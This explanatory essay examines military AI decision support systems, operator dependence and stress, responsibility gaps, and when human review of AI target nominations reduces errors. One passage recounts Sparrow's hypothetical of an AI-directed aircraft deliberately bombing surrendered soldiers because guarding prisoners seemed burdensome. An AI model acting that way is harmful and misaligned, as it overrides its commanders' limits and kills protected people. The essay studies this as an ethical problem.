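# Human dependence on AI in decisions to use lethal force, and operator stress as a target for safeguards

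## What does it mean to depend on a machine when authorising force?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to gather and sort intelligence, find and rank possible targets, and propose attacks. With much of this software, a commander or operator (the approver) must still authorise the strike. Researchers call such software a decision support system. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, review its reported use by the United States, in the Russia–Ukraine war and in the Israel–Hamas war. They are wary of the word "support" because a system can weaken a person's part in a decision as well as strengthen it.

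In an invented case, an officer in an operations room sees an overhead image of a two-storey building on her screen. Beside the image are the label "command post", a confidence score of 0.91 and a countdown from ninety seconds. She can press "approve" or "reject". What does she know about the building that did not come from the machine?

The officer knows her rules of engagement and something about the war, but she may know nothing about this building beyond what is on the screen. The same model produced the label and the score, so the score doesn't independently confirm the label. Other software picked the image out of hours of footage, and the countdown rests on a prediction of when the people inside will leave. Boyd, a former US Army and Marine officer, explains in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence to Modern Weaponry* (Boyd, Conn and Trabucco, 2025) that a model becomes more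 likely to err the further its input strays from its training data. The 0.91 score may therefore be less reliable if this town differs from the places in the training images, and nothing on the screen shows how much it differs. If a patrol had walked past that morning and radioed in what it saw, the officer would have the same screen and the same two buttons, but she would also have evidence that didn't come from the software.

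### Where AI enters the targeting process

The targeting process covers finding, identifying, approving, striking and assessing a target. Armed forces divide it differently, but *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several published doctrines into four phases. Commanders set the goals; staff identify targets, draw up lists and choose the means of attack; forces carry out the mission; and staff assess the result. In practice the phases overlap and loop back, and a decision to strike can begin well before anyone fires.

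Blanchard and Bruun think the use of AI to set the goals is still mostly an aspiration. From the second phase on, AI can be used at almost every step, as the example of the officer's building shows.

Dependence begins with sensing, because sensors collect far more data than analysts can watch. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military systems, describes Palantir's MetaConstellation, which merges data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors and social media posts. The next step is identification, in which a model labels a shape in an image as a vehicle, a launcher or a headquarters. Boyd regards this automatic recognition as the source of almost every other military use of AI, and Project Maven, the US military's first AI project, began with it in 2017.

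The software may then nominate the building, which means proposing it for the target list. One way to nominate people is by correlation, where the system flags someone if data on their daily habits resemble data on people already under suspicion. Ranking the list determines which entries the staff see first and, on a busy day, which they see at all.

AI can also help choose the weapon, a step militaries call weaponeering. Blanchard and Bruun mention a US start-up that advertised a chatbot for picking the munition to use against a target, purportedly after training it on military doctrine and the law of war. Some commentators hope AI will help estimate civilian harm by mapping critical infrastructure near the target. During the mission, software can track the target and show which weapons are available, and afterwards it can help assess the damage.

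Each of these steps may take the output of an earlier one as its input. A wrong label at the identification stage passes into the nomination, the ranking and the choice of weapon, and none of those later steps has to check it. Another problem arises if software also assesses the damage at the end of the cycle, because part of what the officer knows about how past recommendations turned out then comes from a machine.

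### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the loop

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. People set general limits beforehand, such as the type of target, the area and the duration, and the weapon applies them to whatever it encounters. With a decision support system, a person makes the decision to attack a specific target, such as a particular building, at the time.

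Blanchard and Bruun point out that an autonomous weapon that classifies a civilian as a combatant will attack that civilian unless something prevents it. A decision support system that makes the same error causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. The approver is therefore supposed to stop the error, but whether she can depends largely on whether she has any means of noticing it.

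The same weapon system can operate with or without a human decision to engage. The American Patriot air defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which it engages on its own. This distinction does not depend on whether the system contains AI. Boyd points out that Patriot and the US Navy's Close-In Weapon System can both engage targets without human intervention, and that neither contains AI in the modern sense.

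*Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) sets out a second group of terms, the usual ones for describing a person's role in the decision. With a human in the loop, the system does not attack until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person stops it, and that person may have only a short time to do so. If the officer in the example does nothing before the countdown reaches zero, the proposal lapses if she is in the loop, and the missile launches if she is on it. The display could look the same in both cases.

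Neither position guarantees much. Bode warns that a person at the end of the process can be there only to give a reassuring appearance of control. Diplomats and campaigners therefore ask for *meaningful* human control, in which people have enough understanding, time and power over a use of force to be answerable for it. Blanchard and Bruun describe how, when this fails badly, operators passively approve whatever comes up, and a decision support system becomes a de facto autonomous weapon even though a human is formally still in the loop.

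### Cognitive dependence and cognitive autonomy

Describing what is missing in that last case requires terms for the person's judgement as well as for their place in the procedure. Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins*, an essay in the Stanford International Policy Review, offers two. It builds on an earlier piece that its author wrote with Boyd for The Republic. According to the essay, that piece treated cognitive autonomy as a by-product of several factors, including the ability to conceive a desired end state and control over the "choice architecture", meaning the options in front of a person and how they are laid out.

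The Stanford essay describes cognitive autonomy as the ability to determine when a choice should stand and when it should change, given a thorough understanding of the context, the influences at work and the aim. It distinguishes this from agency, which is control over one's actions. The officer has full agency, since nobody is forcing her to press the button. But on the essay's view, she cannot claim the decision as her own if the reasoning behind it is not hers.

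Cognitive dependence is the opposite: people trust machines to acquire, process and present the critical information. The essay proposes testing for it by checking whether the human has inputs independent of the machine's. Real oversight is plausible if they do, but might be an illusion if they rely on the same inputs as the machine.

Whether the officer had an input independent of the machine is a good first question to ask of any strike approval, but it is a little crude. An officer who opens the raw footage behind a label may see that the "antenna" on the roof is a washing line. She has used the same input as the classifier and still caught its mistake, because she could examine the footage herself. Conversely, a written report from an analyst in another room looks like an independent input, but if the analyst wrote it after reading the same system's output, the report and the output come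 from the same source.

It therefore helps to include in the definitions whether a person can test what the machine provides. Cognitive dependence means that a person's judgement rests on information and reasoning that come from a machine and that the person cannot test. It is full when nothing else informs the decision. Cognitive autonomy is a person's ability to form, test and change a judgement on grounds the machine does not control. Dependence differs from automation bias, which is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than its reliability warrants. A fully dependent approver might give the output exactly the weight it warrants and still have no other information or reasoning to check it against.

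The essay's other main point concerns who controls the options. Suppose the officer investigates the building thoroughly and establishes that it is a command post. The software still selected that building from perhaps hundreds and gave her two buttons. It did not offer the options of waiting a day, sending a patrol or striking the access road instead. Stanford FSI holds that a system that controls the number and variety of choices can steer people towards ones they would not have made independently, often without their noticing, and concludes that "losing control over choice architecture means losing control over reasoning itself."

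That conclusion seems too strong, because a person can notice that a menu offers too few options and ask for a different one. But to do this she needs time and some grounds for suspicion, and a well-presented menu gives her few. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor* describes a slower version of the same process, called "cognitive compression", in which commanders stay nominally in charge while the tools narrow the options they perceive.

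### Degrees of dependence

The Stanford essay treats dependence as a spectrum. According to Bode, a decision support system may describe a situation, predict what will happen or prescribe a course of action. These functions mark some of the points on that spectrum, and the rough scale below adds military examples.

1. The software displays data and a person interprets it. Nadibaidze and colleagues give the example of a tool that works out an aircraft's range from variables such as fuel and speed. Tools of this older, rule-based kind always return the same output for the same input, so a doubtful user can redo the sum by hand.

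2. The software selects and labels material. A system from the firm Primer, by the company's own account, scans intercepted audio for things like place names and weapons, translates the Russian into English and boils it down to bullet points. Someone who reads only the summary cannot tell what it left out. If the recording survives, a Russian speaker can still go back and listen.

3. The software nominates and ranks targets. Lavender, which the Israeli military has reportedly used, combines patterns of phone calls, messaging metadata, social media connections and changes of residence into a risk score for each person, and its output ranks people by that score. Gospel locates and evaluates buildings and other structures. Wood and colleagues see an important break at this point. Help with intelligence need not displace human judgement about whom to attack, whereas a system of nominations lets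 people offload that very decision.

4. The software proposes a whole course of action. Boyd and colleagues sketch a chain in which a drone recognises targets and passes them to a decision support system in a command centre. That system matches weapons to thousands of targets and sends a firing order to a missile battery, where more AI picks the safest position to fire from. People work along this chain, but a person at one link may see little beyond what the previous machine passed on.

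5. Nothing but the machine's output informs the decision. A Patriot crew in manual mode would be in this position if the radar track and the system's own classification were all it had, and that takes no modern AI. Blanchard and Bruun raise a similar worry about Gospel. A person formally authorises each strike, but the system is reportedly geared to such quick cycles of recommendation that, without well-designed controls, it could tip into automating the decisions in practice.

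The scale describes a person's position, which does not always match the autonomy of the weapon. The Ukrainian firm TAF Drones sells a "Last Mile" module that it says keeps a drone on target even after jamming has cut the link to its operator. If an operator identifies a tank by eye on the video feed and then loses the connection, the weapon finishes the attack alone, but the operator still made the judgement that it was a tank. The officer with the building has more formal control over her strike but may have contributed far less to the judgement behind it.

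The degree of dependence on a system also varies with the circumstances. Staff can exercise more judgement over the same ranked list when they have an afternoon and their own sources than when they have ninety seconds. *Losing the Loop*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the US National Defense University, treats levels of autonomy as adjustable. It calls for deeper human involvement in high-risk situations and allows more autonomy, with safeguards, in time-sensitive ones. But a strike approval is often both high-risk and time-sensitive, and the two rules then conflict.

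### Two claims in dispute

One claim is that full dependence on a machine is unacceptable when the decision is lethal. Under this claim, an approver could still use software at every step of the targeting process, as long as something the machine does not control also influences the decision. Some who accept the claim hold that killing a person on a verdict nobody has examined is wrong even when the verdict is correct. Others care mainly about uncaught mistakes, so a sufficiently accurate machine would weaken their objection.

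The Stanford essay takes a weaker position than the claim, saying that the right amount of cognitive autonomy is sometimes a lot and sometimes very little. It calls this a normative judgement that needs more precision. Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur*, written about generative AI, says commanders should avoid drifting towards machine-led reasoning at the strategic level, and should permit it at the operational and tactical levels "only by deliberate fiat". Many individual strikes fall within those lower levels.

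The other claim is that removing the approver's stress is not a realistic safeguard. Acute stress is the short-term bodily and mental response to threat, or to demands that exceed a person's resources. It is distinct from workload, fatigue and lasting trauma. Removing it is an appealing idea because calmer approvers might rely less on the machine's answer. Bode, citing work by Parasuraman and Manzey from 2010, reports that people's uncritical deference to automated outputs increases in the high-pressure, high-stress situations typical of war. Stress was also a problem for military judgement long before AI. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US defence institute in Hawaii, observes that fear and time pressure have always shaped human decisions in war and made them opaque.

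Someone could reject the proposal on either of two grounds, and the evidence might support one without the other. One is that nobody can reduce the stress of decisions to use lethal force enough to matter. The other is that calmer approvers would not reliably make safer decisions. How much calm could help the officer in the example depends partly on what other information she has, because even with her pulse at sixty she would be looking at the same label, score and picture of a roof.

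## Is it wrong to kill on a judgement only the machine has made?

Suppose the officer presses "approve" and the building turns out to be a command post with only enemy soldiers inside. The strike went as well as a strike can, but many people would still object to the way she decided. Their objection can take the form of a short argument:

1. Whoever authorises a killing must have reasons for thinking it permissible to attack this target.
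2. A fully dependent approver has only the machine's output.
3. The machine's output does not by itself give her such reasons.
4. So a fully dependent approver who authorises a killing does so without the reasons she must have.

It is easy to leave out premise 3, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it, because the output might itself be a good reason.

The argument is about the approver's conduct, whatever the outcome. If the people inside turn out to be soldiers she is permitted to attack, perhaps she has not wronged them, but she has still risked lives without grounds for thinking the risk justified. Someone who cares only about outcomes will see premise 1 as a rule of thumb at most.

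### Testing the premises

Premise 1 rests partly on what the approver owes to other people. Sparrow (2007) argues in *Killer Robots* that the relatives of someone killed in war are entitled to know who is responsible and what that person's reasons were. An officer who can only repeat the number on her screen has little to tell them. In the DKI APCSS chapter on responsibility in war, Lukas Filler compares trusting an algorithm without questioning it to ordering fire based on an unverified report.

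The words "this target" are a problem, though, because armed forces have used some weapons and tactics for decades without choosing a specific target. The international lawyer Heller lists several in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. A helicopter crew that gets a sonar contact can drop a Mark 46 torpedo, which seeks out any submarine within its range. The Cold War CAPTOR mine lay in deep water and fired at any submarine whose sound it classified as Soviet. In barrage fire, gunners fill an area with shells without aiming at anyone in particular.

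A defender of premise 1 can respond by loosening it to require only that the approver have reasons to think that whatever she attacks will be a permissible target. The torpedo crew may not know which submarine they will hit, but they may have good grounds for treating every submarine in those waters as hostile. The officer with the building still fails the looser test unless she has grounds for trusting the software. A defender could also keep the strict version and accept that some established practices violate it. Sparrow does something similar with anti-personnel mines, arguing that they are immoral partly because nobody takes responsibility for who dies.

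Premise 2 is true by definition, but it covers fewer people than it might seem to. An officer who has read the results of a fair test of the classifier knows something besides its output, so she isn't fully dependent. The argument applies most clearly to an approver who doesn't know how often the software is wrong in places like this one.

Most of the dispute is about premise 3. A score of 0.91 is a strong reason if independent testers found that, in towns like this one, about 91 in 100 buildings with that score were military, but it may be no reason at all if nobody has checked. Commanders rely on radar, maps and analysts' reports in much the same way, so a critic has to explain why software is different.

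People may accept the argument for quite different reasons. They may fear that nobody will answer for a wrongful death, that such a killing fails to respect the person killed, or that the machine's judgement will be worse than a human's. A machine more accurate than any human would ease some of these worries much more than others.

### Who answers for a wrongful death

Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Otherwise, he says, we treat our enemies like vermin. He imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because the AI has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. He asks who should stand trial for the killings.

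The programmers are at fault only if they were negligent. They may have warned the buyers that the system could attack the wrong targets, and a system that learns from experience will make choices its makers could not predict or control. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commander looks like a better candidate, since an artillery officer answers for shells that land off target. But Sparrow thinks this comparison fails if the weapon really chooses its own targets, because the commander's orders then no longer determine what it does. No one can hold the machine responsible either, because punishment requires something that can suffer, and he doubts that machines ever will. He compares the weapon to a child soldier, who has enough autonomy to act outside the commander's control but not enough to deserve punishment.

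Philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*. An army can declare the commander responsible anyway, but Sparrow thinks it would then risk punishing someone for acts he could not control. In his view, using such weapons is therefore unfair either to their potential victims or to the commander.

Sparrow accepts that requiring human approval avoids the problem in the short to medium term, but he also describes a case much closer to the officer's. An AI interprets radar data and shows a fighter pilot icons that mark each object as friend or foe. If the pilot shoots down a friendly aircraft because its icon was wrong, can we still hold the pilot responsible? The same question arises for the officer. Her approval is on record, but it is hard to blame her for an error she had no means of detecting. It is more plausible to blame her for agreeing to work that way, or for never asking how the software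 had been tested.

Several writers think armed forces can fill the gap:

- Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, and propose a "blank check": a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does.
- Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already provides a way to settle who is responsible.
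- Filler regards any gap as a deliberate or negligent choice by the institution. He gives the example of a US Navy captain who is asleep in her cabin when her ship has a negligent collision. The navy relieves her of command anyway, because she was supposed to build a crew that acts responsibly without her.
- Heller asks whether the gap would be any larger than the one that exists with human soldiers. An operator who keeps using a weapon he knows has behaved unpredictably can hardly plead ignorance, and orders and programming leave traces.

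These replies show that an army can always arrange for someone to answer, but that person may not deserve the blame. The sleeping captain was at fault because she trained and supervised the crew badly. A general who agreed in advance to answer for well-tested software may not be at fault if it then fails in a way nobody could have foreseen. He also can't give the relatives what Sparrow says they are owed, because he can explain why he fielded the software but has no reasons of his own for striking that building.

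Others deny that there is a gap to fill. Michael Robillard, who argues against Sparrow in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, summed up his view in a 2017 Oxford Uehiro Centre post, *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong*, as "no killer robots, just us". Heller similarly says that a weapon only carries out targeting rules that people gave it. This fits a rule such as "fire if the image matches the database with more than 95% probability" quite well, but it fits a trained classifier less well, since people chose the training images but nobody wrote down the features by which it recognises a command post.

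Oimann and Tollon (2024) think researchers in this debate often talk past each other because they don't spell out their metaphysical assumptions. The case of the general seems to be an example. If responsibility is a role that an institution assigns, he is responsible and there is no gap, but if it depends on what a person knew and controlled, there may well be one. Greater accuracy makes the problem less frequent but doesn't settle it, because even a very accurate machine will sometimes cause a wrongful death, and the victim's relatives will still want to know who is responsible.

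### Respect for the person killed

Christof Heyns, a former UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued that a machine cannot do justice to the gravity of a decision to use force, even if it is more accurate than humans. In a passage that Heller quotes, Heyns says a human should decide afresh each time. Rosert and Sauer, whom Heller also quotes, object that an autonomous weapon reduces its victim to a data point. These objections are *deontological*, meaning they hold even if the weapon produces the best outcome.

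It's hard to see what the officer's presence adds if she only reads a score and presses a button. She seems to meet Heyns's demand because she is a human making the decision, but she has paid no attention to anyone in the building, only to a number. So if the dignity argument works against autonomous weapons, it probably works against full dependence as well.

Heller replies that the argument would rule out much ordinary warfare. To the crew of a B-52 bomber at 25,000 feet, the people below are just as nameless and faceless. He says most drone killings are "signature strikes", in which operators target groups of men who show characteristics associated with terrorist activity but whose identities they don't know. He also doesn't think victims care in the way critics suppose, since someone under bombardment cannot tell whether a person or a program chose the target.

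This is a serious problem for anyone who accepts high-altitude bombing but rejects AI targeting on grounds of dignity. They could reject signature strikes too, or they could argue that respect requires only that someone in the process has thought about the target. A bomber crew may know nothing about the people below, but an intelligence officer may have spent a week studying the site and be able to say why it is on the list. On this view, the person approving the strike could depend on the machine as long as someone like that officer didn't. But the requirement would not be met if software nominated the building and nobody had studied it.

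The philosopher Leonard Kahn suggests a standard that doesn't mention human thought at all. Writing in a collection edited by Lucas, Syse and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical challenges in AI-enhanced military operations*, he says an action in a just war shows basic respect for human dignity if and only if:

- it is militarily necessary;
- it involves a distinction between combatants and non-combatants;
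- it does not target non-combatants;
- it minimises incidental harm to them.

Kahn argues that an autonomous weapon respects human dignity if it acts as a responsible combatant would, but he leaves open whether any weapon can. On his view, the objection from dignity would not apply to a machine that was accurate enough, while on Heyns's view accuracy is irrelevant to that objection.

Heller admits he can't refute the uncompromising view, because one either accepts its premises or doesn't. But several critics of autonomous weapons give weight to outcomes. In a 2016 article, Sparrow granted that if such weapons killed fewer non-combatants, there would be a strong consequentialist case for them regardless of other ethical concerns. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser wrote that cutting civilian deaths in a conflict from 10,000 to 1,000 might very well override their own objection that machines can't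 act for the right reasons. These critics give dignity some weight, and the remaining dispute is over how many lives it could outweigh.

### What greater accuracy does and doesn't settle

Suppose, with invented numbers, that experienced staff using their own sources pick the wrong building in 20 of every 100 strikes, and the machine in 9. Relying on the machine prevents 11 mistaken strikes. Someone who objects only to the quality of the machine's judgement should welcome this, but someone who objects on grounds of respect has to explain why avoiding that reliance justifies 11 more mistaken strikes.

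The comparison assumes that the number of strikes stays the same. If the machine's speed leads the force to carry out 300 strikes instead of 100, a 9% error rate produces 27 mistakes, more than the staff made. Similarly, Heller thinks the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is that by reducing casualties they would make it easier for democracies to go to war, although he adds that most weapons of the past century have done the same.

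Who suffers the errors may also matter. In *War and Technology*, the ethicist French gives the example of a medical triage system that makes fewer mistakes overall than human medics but consistently underestimates the chances of patients of one race or gender. She thinks using it would be unethical. A targeting system could similarly do better than people on average but make most of its mistakes in one district, perhaps because the houses there look unlike those in its training images.

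French also describes a case from Somalia in 1992, when Colonel Michael Campbell, a US Marine, had orders to destroy three tanks on the edge of a poor civilian community. As his unit approached, the tanks' turrets turned towards it, and his subordinates urgently asked permission to fire. He refused, without quite knowing why. Then the hatches opened and children climbed out. The crews had abandoned the tanks during the night, and the children had been playing inside.

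French asks how much more pressure Campbell would have felt if an AI system had firmly identified the tanks as urgent targets. The story is weak evidence that human instinct is generally reliable, though, since people retell it because Campbell was right. Heller cites an estimate by Gregory McNeal that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, so people often got this wrong. The story does show that a person may notice something a system would miss. How often this happens, compared with how often people override a correct machine, is an empirical question.

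### The case for accepting dependence

Heller mainly objects that critics compare machines with an idealised human. He takes up a scenario in which children point realistic toy guns at a soldier while their mother looks on in fear. To spare them, the soldier has to read the mother's expression correctly, see that the children are playing, infer that they aren't taking part in the fighting, and lower his weapon in time. Critics say that only a human could do this. Heller adds that the soldier is a new recruit who hasn't slept for thirty-six hours, is terrified, and recently saw a close friend die. Such a soldier could in principle judge well, but he's quite likely to shoot.

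The complaint is fair, and it applies to people at desks too. Heller expects most of the same cognitive biases to affect whoever supervises a weapon during combat. His preferred alternative is what M. L. Cummings calls "meaningful human certification", in which people decide calmly, before the battle, which kinds of target are lawful and whether the weapon can find and hit them at least as well as soldiers could.

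But Heller also idealises one side of his comparison, because he compares the humans we already have with a machine he expects to have eventually. French warns against this kind of optimism, which she blames on "sales pitches". Appealing to certification does not justify full dependence either, because the people who certify the system have examined it and have reasons for relying on it. Heller and his critics still disagree about whether reasons that someone formed before the battle, about a whole class of targets, are enough to justify an individual killing.

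In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Arkin argues for machines partly by describing how troops behave. He cites a 2006 survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office. About 10% reported mistreating non-combatants, by damaging property or by unnecessarily hitting or kicking someone. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants as those with low levels.

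Arkin argues that a robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it's unsure, where a frightened soldier might shoot first. Its designers can leave out the emotions that cloud judgement, and it can combine data from more sources, far faster, than a person can. It could also avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin thinks this contributed to the American cruiser USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Heller describes the same event as a case of too little trust in a machine, because the operators ignored information in the ship's Aegis combat system that the aircraft was climbing.

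This is a strong case, since deferring to the machine's data might have saved everyone on board, but Arkin's argument only partly applies to the officer. She is in no danger, so a machine's lack of a survival instinct is much less of an advantage. The survey covered troops on the ground in Iraq, and it shows how far people fall short, but it doesn't show that a machine would do better.

In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin describes his laboratory's work as "baby-steps", with a prototype tested only in simulation. He says machines could eventually outperform soldiers in narrow, bounded situations, "but not soon and not easily", and he supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards. But if machines did outperform soldiers, he thinks there might be a moral imperative to use them.

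Filler argues that a commander who chooses a slower or less discriminating human process, when a more precise and rigorously constrained AI tool is available, accepts foreseeable and avoidable harm, and that abstaining from the tool doesn't absolve her. But Filler also says that commanders cannot ethically use a system that nobody reliably understands in the situation at hand, and that a simpler, more predictable system may therefore be preferable to a more advanced one. So refusing the tool is wrong only if the commander has grounds for believing that it's better. It remains unclear how much proof she should wait for when waiting also leads to deaths.

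Lauren Kahn, a research analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives a different sort of example in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025). The US Navy tells F/A-18 fighter pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the angle the aircraft needs to clear the deck, and a pilot who corrects it by hand makes a crash more likely. Kahn quotes the flight manual as telling pilots to "attempt to remain out of the loop" while closely monitoring the sequence.

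Here human intervention makes things worse, and the pilot is right to trust the computer with her life. Anyone who thinks that a responsible person must always be able to step in needs to deal with this example. But it differs from a strike approval in several ways:

- Everyone agrees on what a successful launch is, and the crew know within seconds whether they've had one. The officer may never learn who was in the building.
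- The navy can compare one launch with many others under similar conditions.
- The pilot bears much of the risk herself, whereas the people in the building bear nearly all the risk of the officer's mistake and have no say in it.
- The computer controls how the aircraft flies. It doesn't choose whom to attack.

Kahn's example of pilots giving up control at launch shows that deferring to a machine can be the responsible choice if people have good evidence about it. She doesn't claim that approvers should defer to targeting software in the same way, and she warns about over-reliance. It is harder to say how much evidence would justify deferring in targeting.

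### Analysts, radar and maps

The hardest objection to the argument from reasons is that commanders have always acted on information they can't check. A battalion commander who orders a strike on a grid reference relies on a map and a radar she can't check herself, and on an analyst whose sources she may never learn. If this is acceptable, defenders of the argument must explain why relying on a classifier is different.

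A classifier could build up a good track record, but that record may mislead. Some people would say that maps differ from classifiers in their track record, because generations of users have found mistakes in maps and mapmakers have corrected them. French describes an experiment by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. It still got most answers right. French reports that far too many of the graduate students who judged it, all of whom had taken a course in machine learning, trusted it until they learned what it was doing. A classifier that recognised command posts by the lorries parked outside could build up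 an excellent record in one town and then mistake a bakery for a command post in the next.

A classifier's record also depends on how common real targets are. A classifier might catch every command post and wrongly flag only 1% of other buildings. In a test on 100 command posts and 100 ordinary buildings, it flags 101 buildings, and about 99% of those flags are correct. In a city with 10 command posts among 10,000 buildings, the same classifier flags the 10 command posts and about 100 other buildings, so only about one flag in eleven is correct. An officer who knew only the test result would greatly overestimate the chance that a flagged building in the city was a command post.

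This is why known limits matter as much as a record. Users can judge a map's limits from its scale and date. Engineers know roughly when a given radar will struggle, and operators learn to expect it. Software could meet this condition if people tested it in the conditions of use and commanders then used it only in those conditions, which is roughly what Heller's certification involves. War makes this difficult, because conditions change and the enemy tries to deceive. French mentions researchers at MIT who got a Google image classifier to mistake a turtle for a rifle by slightly altering the turtle. Decoys fool human analysts too, but people have long experience of how humans are deceived.

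The commander can also ring the analyst and ask how many informants he has, whether they know each other, and what would change his mind. He may hesitate, and she can learn from that too. Filler notes that software can improve on people in one respect, by logging what information it used and which options it rejected. But he distinguishes *traceability*, the ability to reconstruct how an output came about, from *accountability*, which requires a person who answers for it. A log that investigators read a month later doesn't help the officer in her ninety seconds. A chatbot attached to the system could answer her questions immediately, but its answers would be more output from the machine. They would help if they led her to something she could examine, such as the exact moment in the footage when a man carried a radio mast inside.

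A commander can reasonably rely on a well-understood instrument such as a radar or a map, though nobody can question it either, so not every source has to be open to questioning. Questioning seems to matter more when a source has a short track record or unclear limits. A commander can reasonably rely on an analyst with a short record if the analyst can explain his reasoning. The worst case is a source that is new, poorly understood and impossible to question, and a recently fielded targeting system could easily be all three.

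The last difference is in what the operator relies on the source to determine. Kahn describes a series of bombing aids. The Norden bombsight of the Second World War helped the bombardier calculate when to release the bomb. With the GPS-guided kits of the late 1990s, the operator entered coordinates and the bomb steered itself there. In both cases, a person had already chosen the target. With automatic target recognition, the operator specifies a type of target and an area, and the software finds the individual targets.

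Human analysts also decide what counts as a target, so leaving that question to software doesn't make it wholly new. But some of the questions behind a strike aren't purely factual. Even if the building is a command post, someone has to judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Heller grants that this comparison is value-laden and often involves things with no common measure, such as damage to vital civilian infrastructure and the destruction of a tank with four soldiers, but he replies that soldiers are no better at it than machines would be. He may be right, but that doesn't show that a machine could be *more accurate*, because there is no agreed set of right answers to score it against. A commander who defers to a machine on whether a bridge will bear a lorry can point to its record, but it's unclear what would count as a good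 record on whether a strike is worth a family's lives.

Software could therefore meet many of the conditions that make it reasonable to rely on maps and analysts, at least for factual questions and within tested limits. Premise 3 would then be false for that software, since its output would be a good reason. The approver would also no longer be fully dependent, because she would have evidence about the machine from other sources. The argument from reasons still counts against blind reliance, but not against reliance that someone has properly tested.

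Not everyone will accept that evidence about the machine is enough. Suppose a trustworthy source has established that 91 of the 100 similar buildings in a compound are military and 9 are family homes, but not which are which. The officer picks one at random and approves a strike on it. Her chance of being right is 91%, the same as with a well-tested score of 0.91. Someone who thinks this strike would be wrong despite those odds presumably believes that an approver needs a reason that concerns the particular building. Unlike the random pick, the score depends on features of the building, but a fully dependent officer doesn't know what those features are. The two sides still disagree about whether it's enough that the machine responded to them or whether she has to know what they were.

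## When does a human check improve on the machine's verdict?

No error rate will satisfy someone who thinks the officer must know why the software picked a particular building. But people who mainly worry about mistaken strikes need to know whether having an officer review the software's nominations leads to fewer wrongful deaths than approving them all. The officer will catch some of the software's errors and miss others, and will also reject some targets that the software got right.

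### Which errors a reviewer can catch

A second judgement removes errors only to the extent that its own errors are independent of the first's. Suppose one in ten of the machine's nominations is wrong, and the reviewer approves three in ten wrong nominations. If she is no more likely to miss the machine's errors than other errors, 3% of all nominations (0.1 × 0.3) will be wrong but approved. If she misses every error the machine makes, the figure is 10%, and her review removes no errors. Her general accuracy therefore matters less than how often she catches the particular errors this machine makes.

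In a hypothetical case, software nominates 1,000 targets, and 100 of the nominations are wrong. A reviewer with separate evidence rejects 70% of the wrong nominations, but also 5% of the right ones. She stops 70 wrong strikes and discards 45 valid targets. Of the 885 nominations she approves, 30 (3.4%) are wrong, compared with 10% if she had approved everything.

Now suppose 80 of the 100 errors come from data that she and the machine share. Perhaps both rely on an outdated record of what the buildings are used for, like the one reportedly behind a strike in Minab, Iran. Those 80 nominations look sound to her, so she rejects only 5% of them, or 4. She still catches 70% of the other 20, or 14. Of the 937 nominations she approves, 82 (8.8%) are wrong. She is just as skilled and careful as in the first case, but she now catches 18% of the errors instead of 70%.

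An officer who has only the machine's output is even less able to catch its errors. If 10% of 1,000 nominations are wrong and she rejects 50 on a hunch, she can expect to stop 5 wrong strikes and lose 45 sound targets, and 10% of the 950 she approves will still be wrong. She could reject the nominations with the lowest scores, but the software could do that without her.

If trainers test reviewers by planting errors at random among real nominations, the results can overstate how strong a safeguard the review is. Reviewers might catch 70% of the planted errors, but the errors that the software makes in the field may be mostly of a kind that reviewers can't see.

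Separate evidence, such as an assessment by an analyst who hasn't seen the machine's label, makes it less likely that the same thing will mislead both the human and the machine. It doesn't guarantee independent errors, because a plywood missile launcher can look real both in a satellite image and to a drone pilot. A human can also catch a mistake without separate evidence, as the officer who recognised the washing line did by looking at the machine's own footage.

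### When checking costs more than it saves

Reviewing 1,000 nominations at five minutes each takes about 83 hours, and some targets will have moved before the review is finished. In the example with separate evidence, reviewers work about 70 minutes for each wrong strike they stop, compared with more than four and a half hours when the data is mostly shared.

The check also rejects some valid targets, and this drawback matters more as the machine improves. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 nominations are wrong. The same reviewer, with separate evidence, stops 7 wrong strikes but also rejects 5% of the 990 correct nominations, or about 50. The table compares the cases using averages, so some figures aren't whole numbers.

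| Wrong nominations per 1,000 | Reviewer's evidence | Wrong strikes stopped | Sound targets rejected | Sound targets rejected per wrong strike stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Separate | 70 | 45 | 0.6 |
| 100 | Shared for 80 of the errors | 18 | 45 | 2.5 |
| 10 | Separate | 7 | 49.5 | 7.1 |
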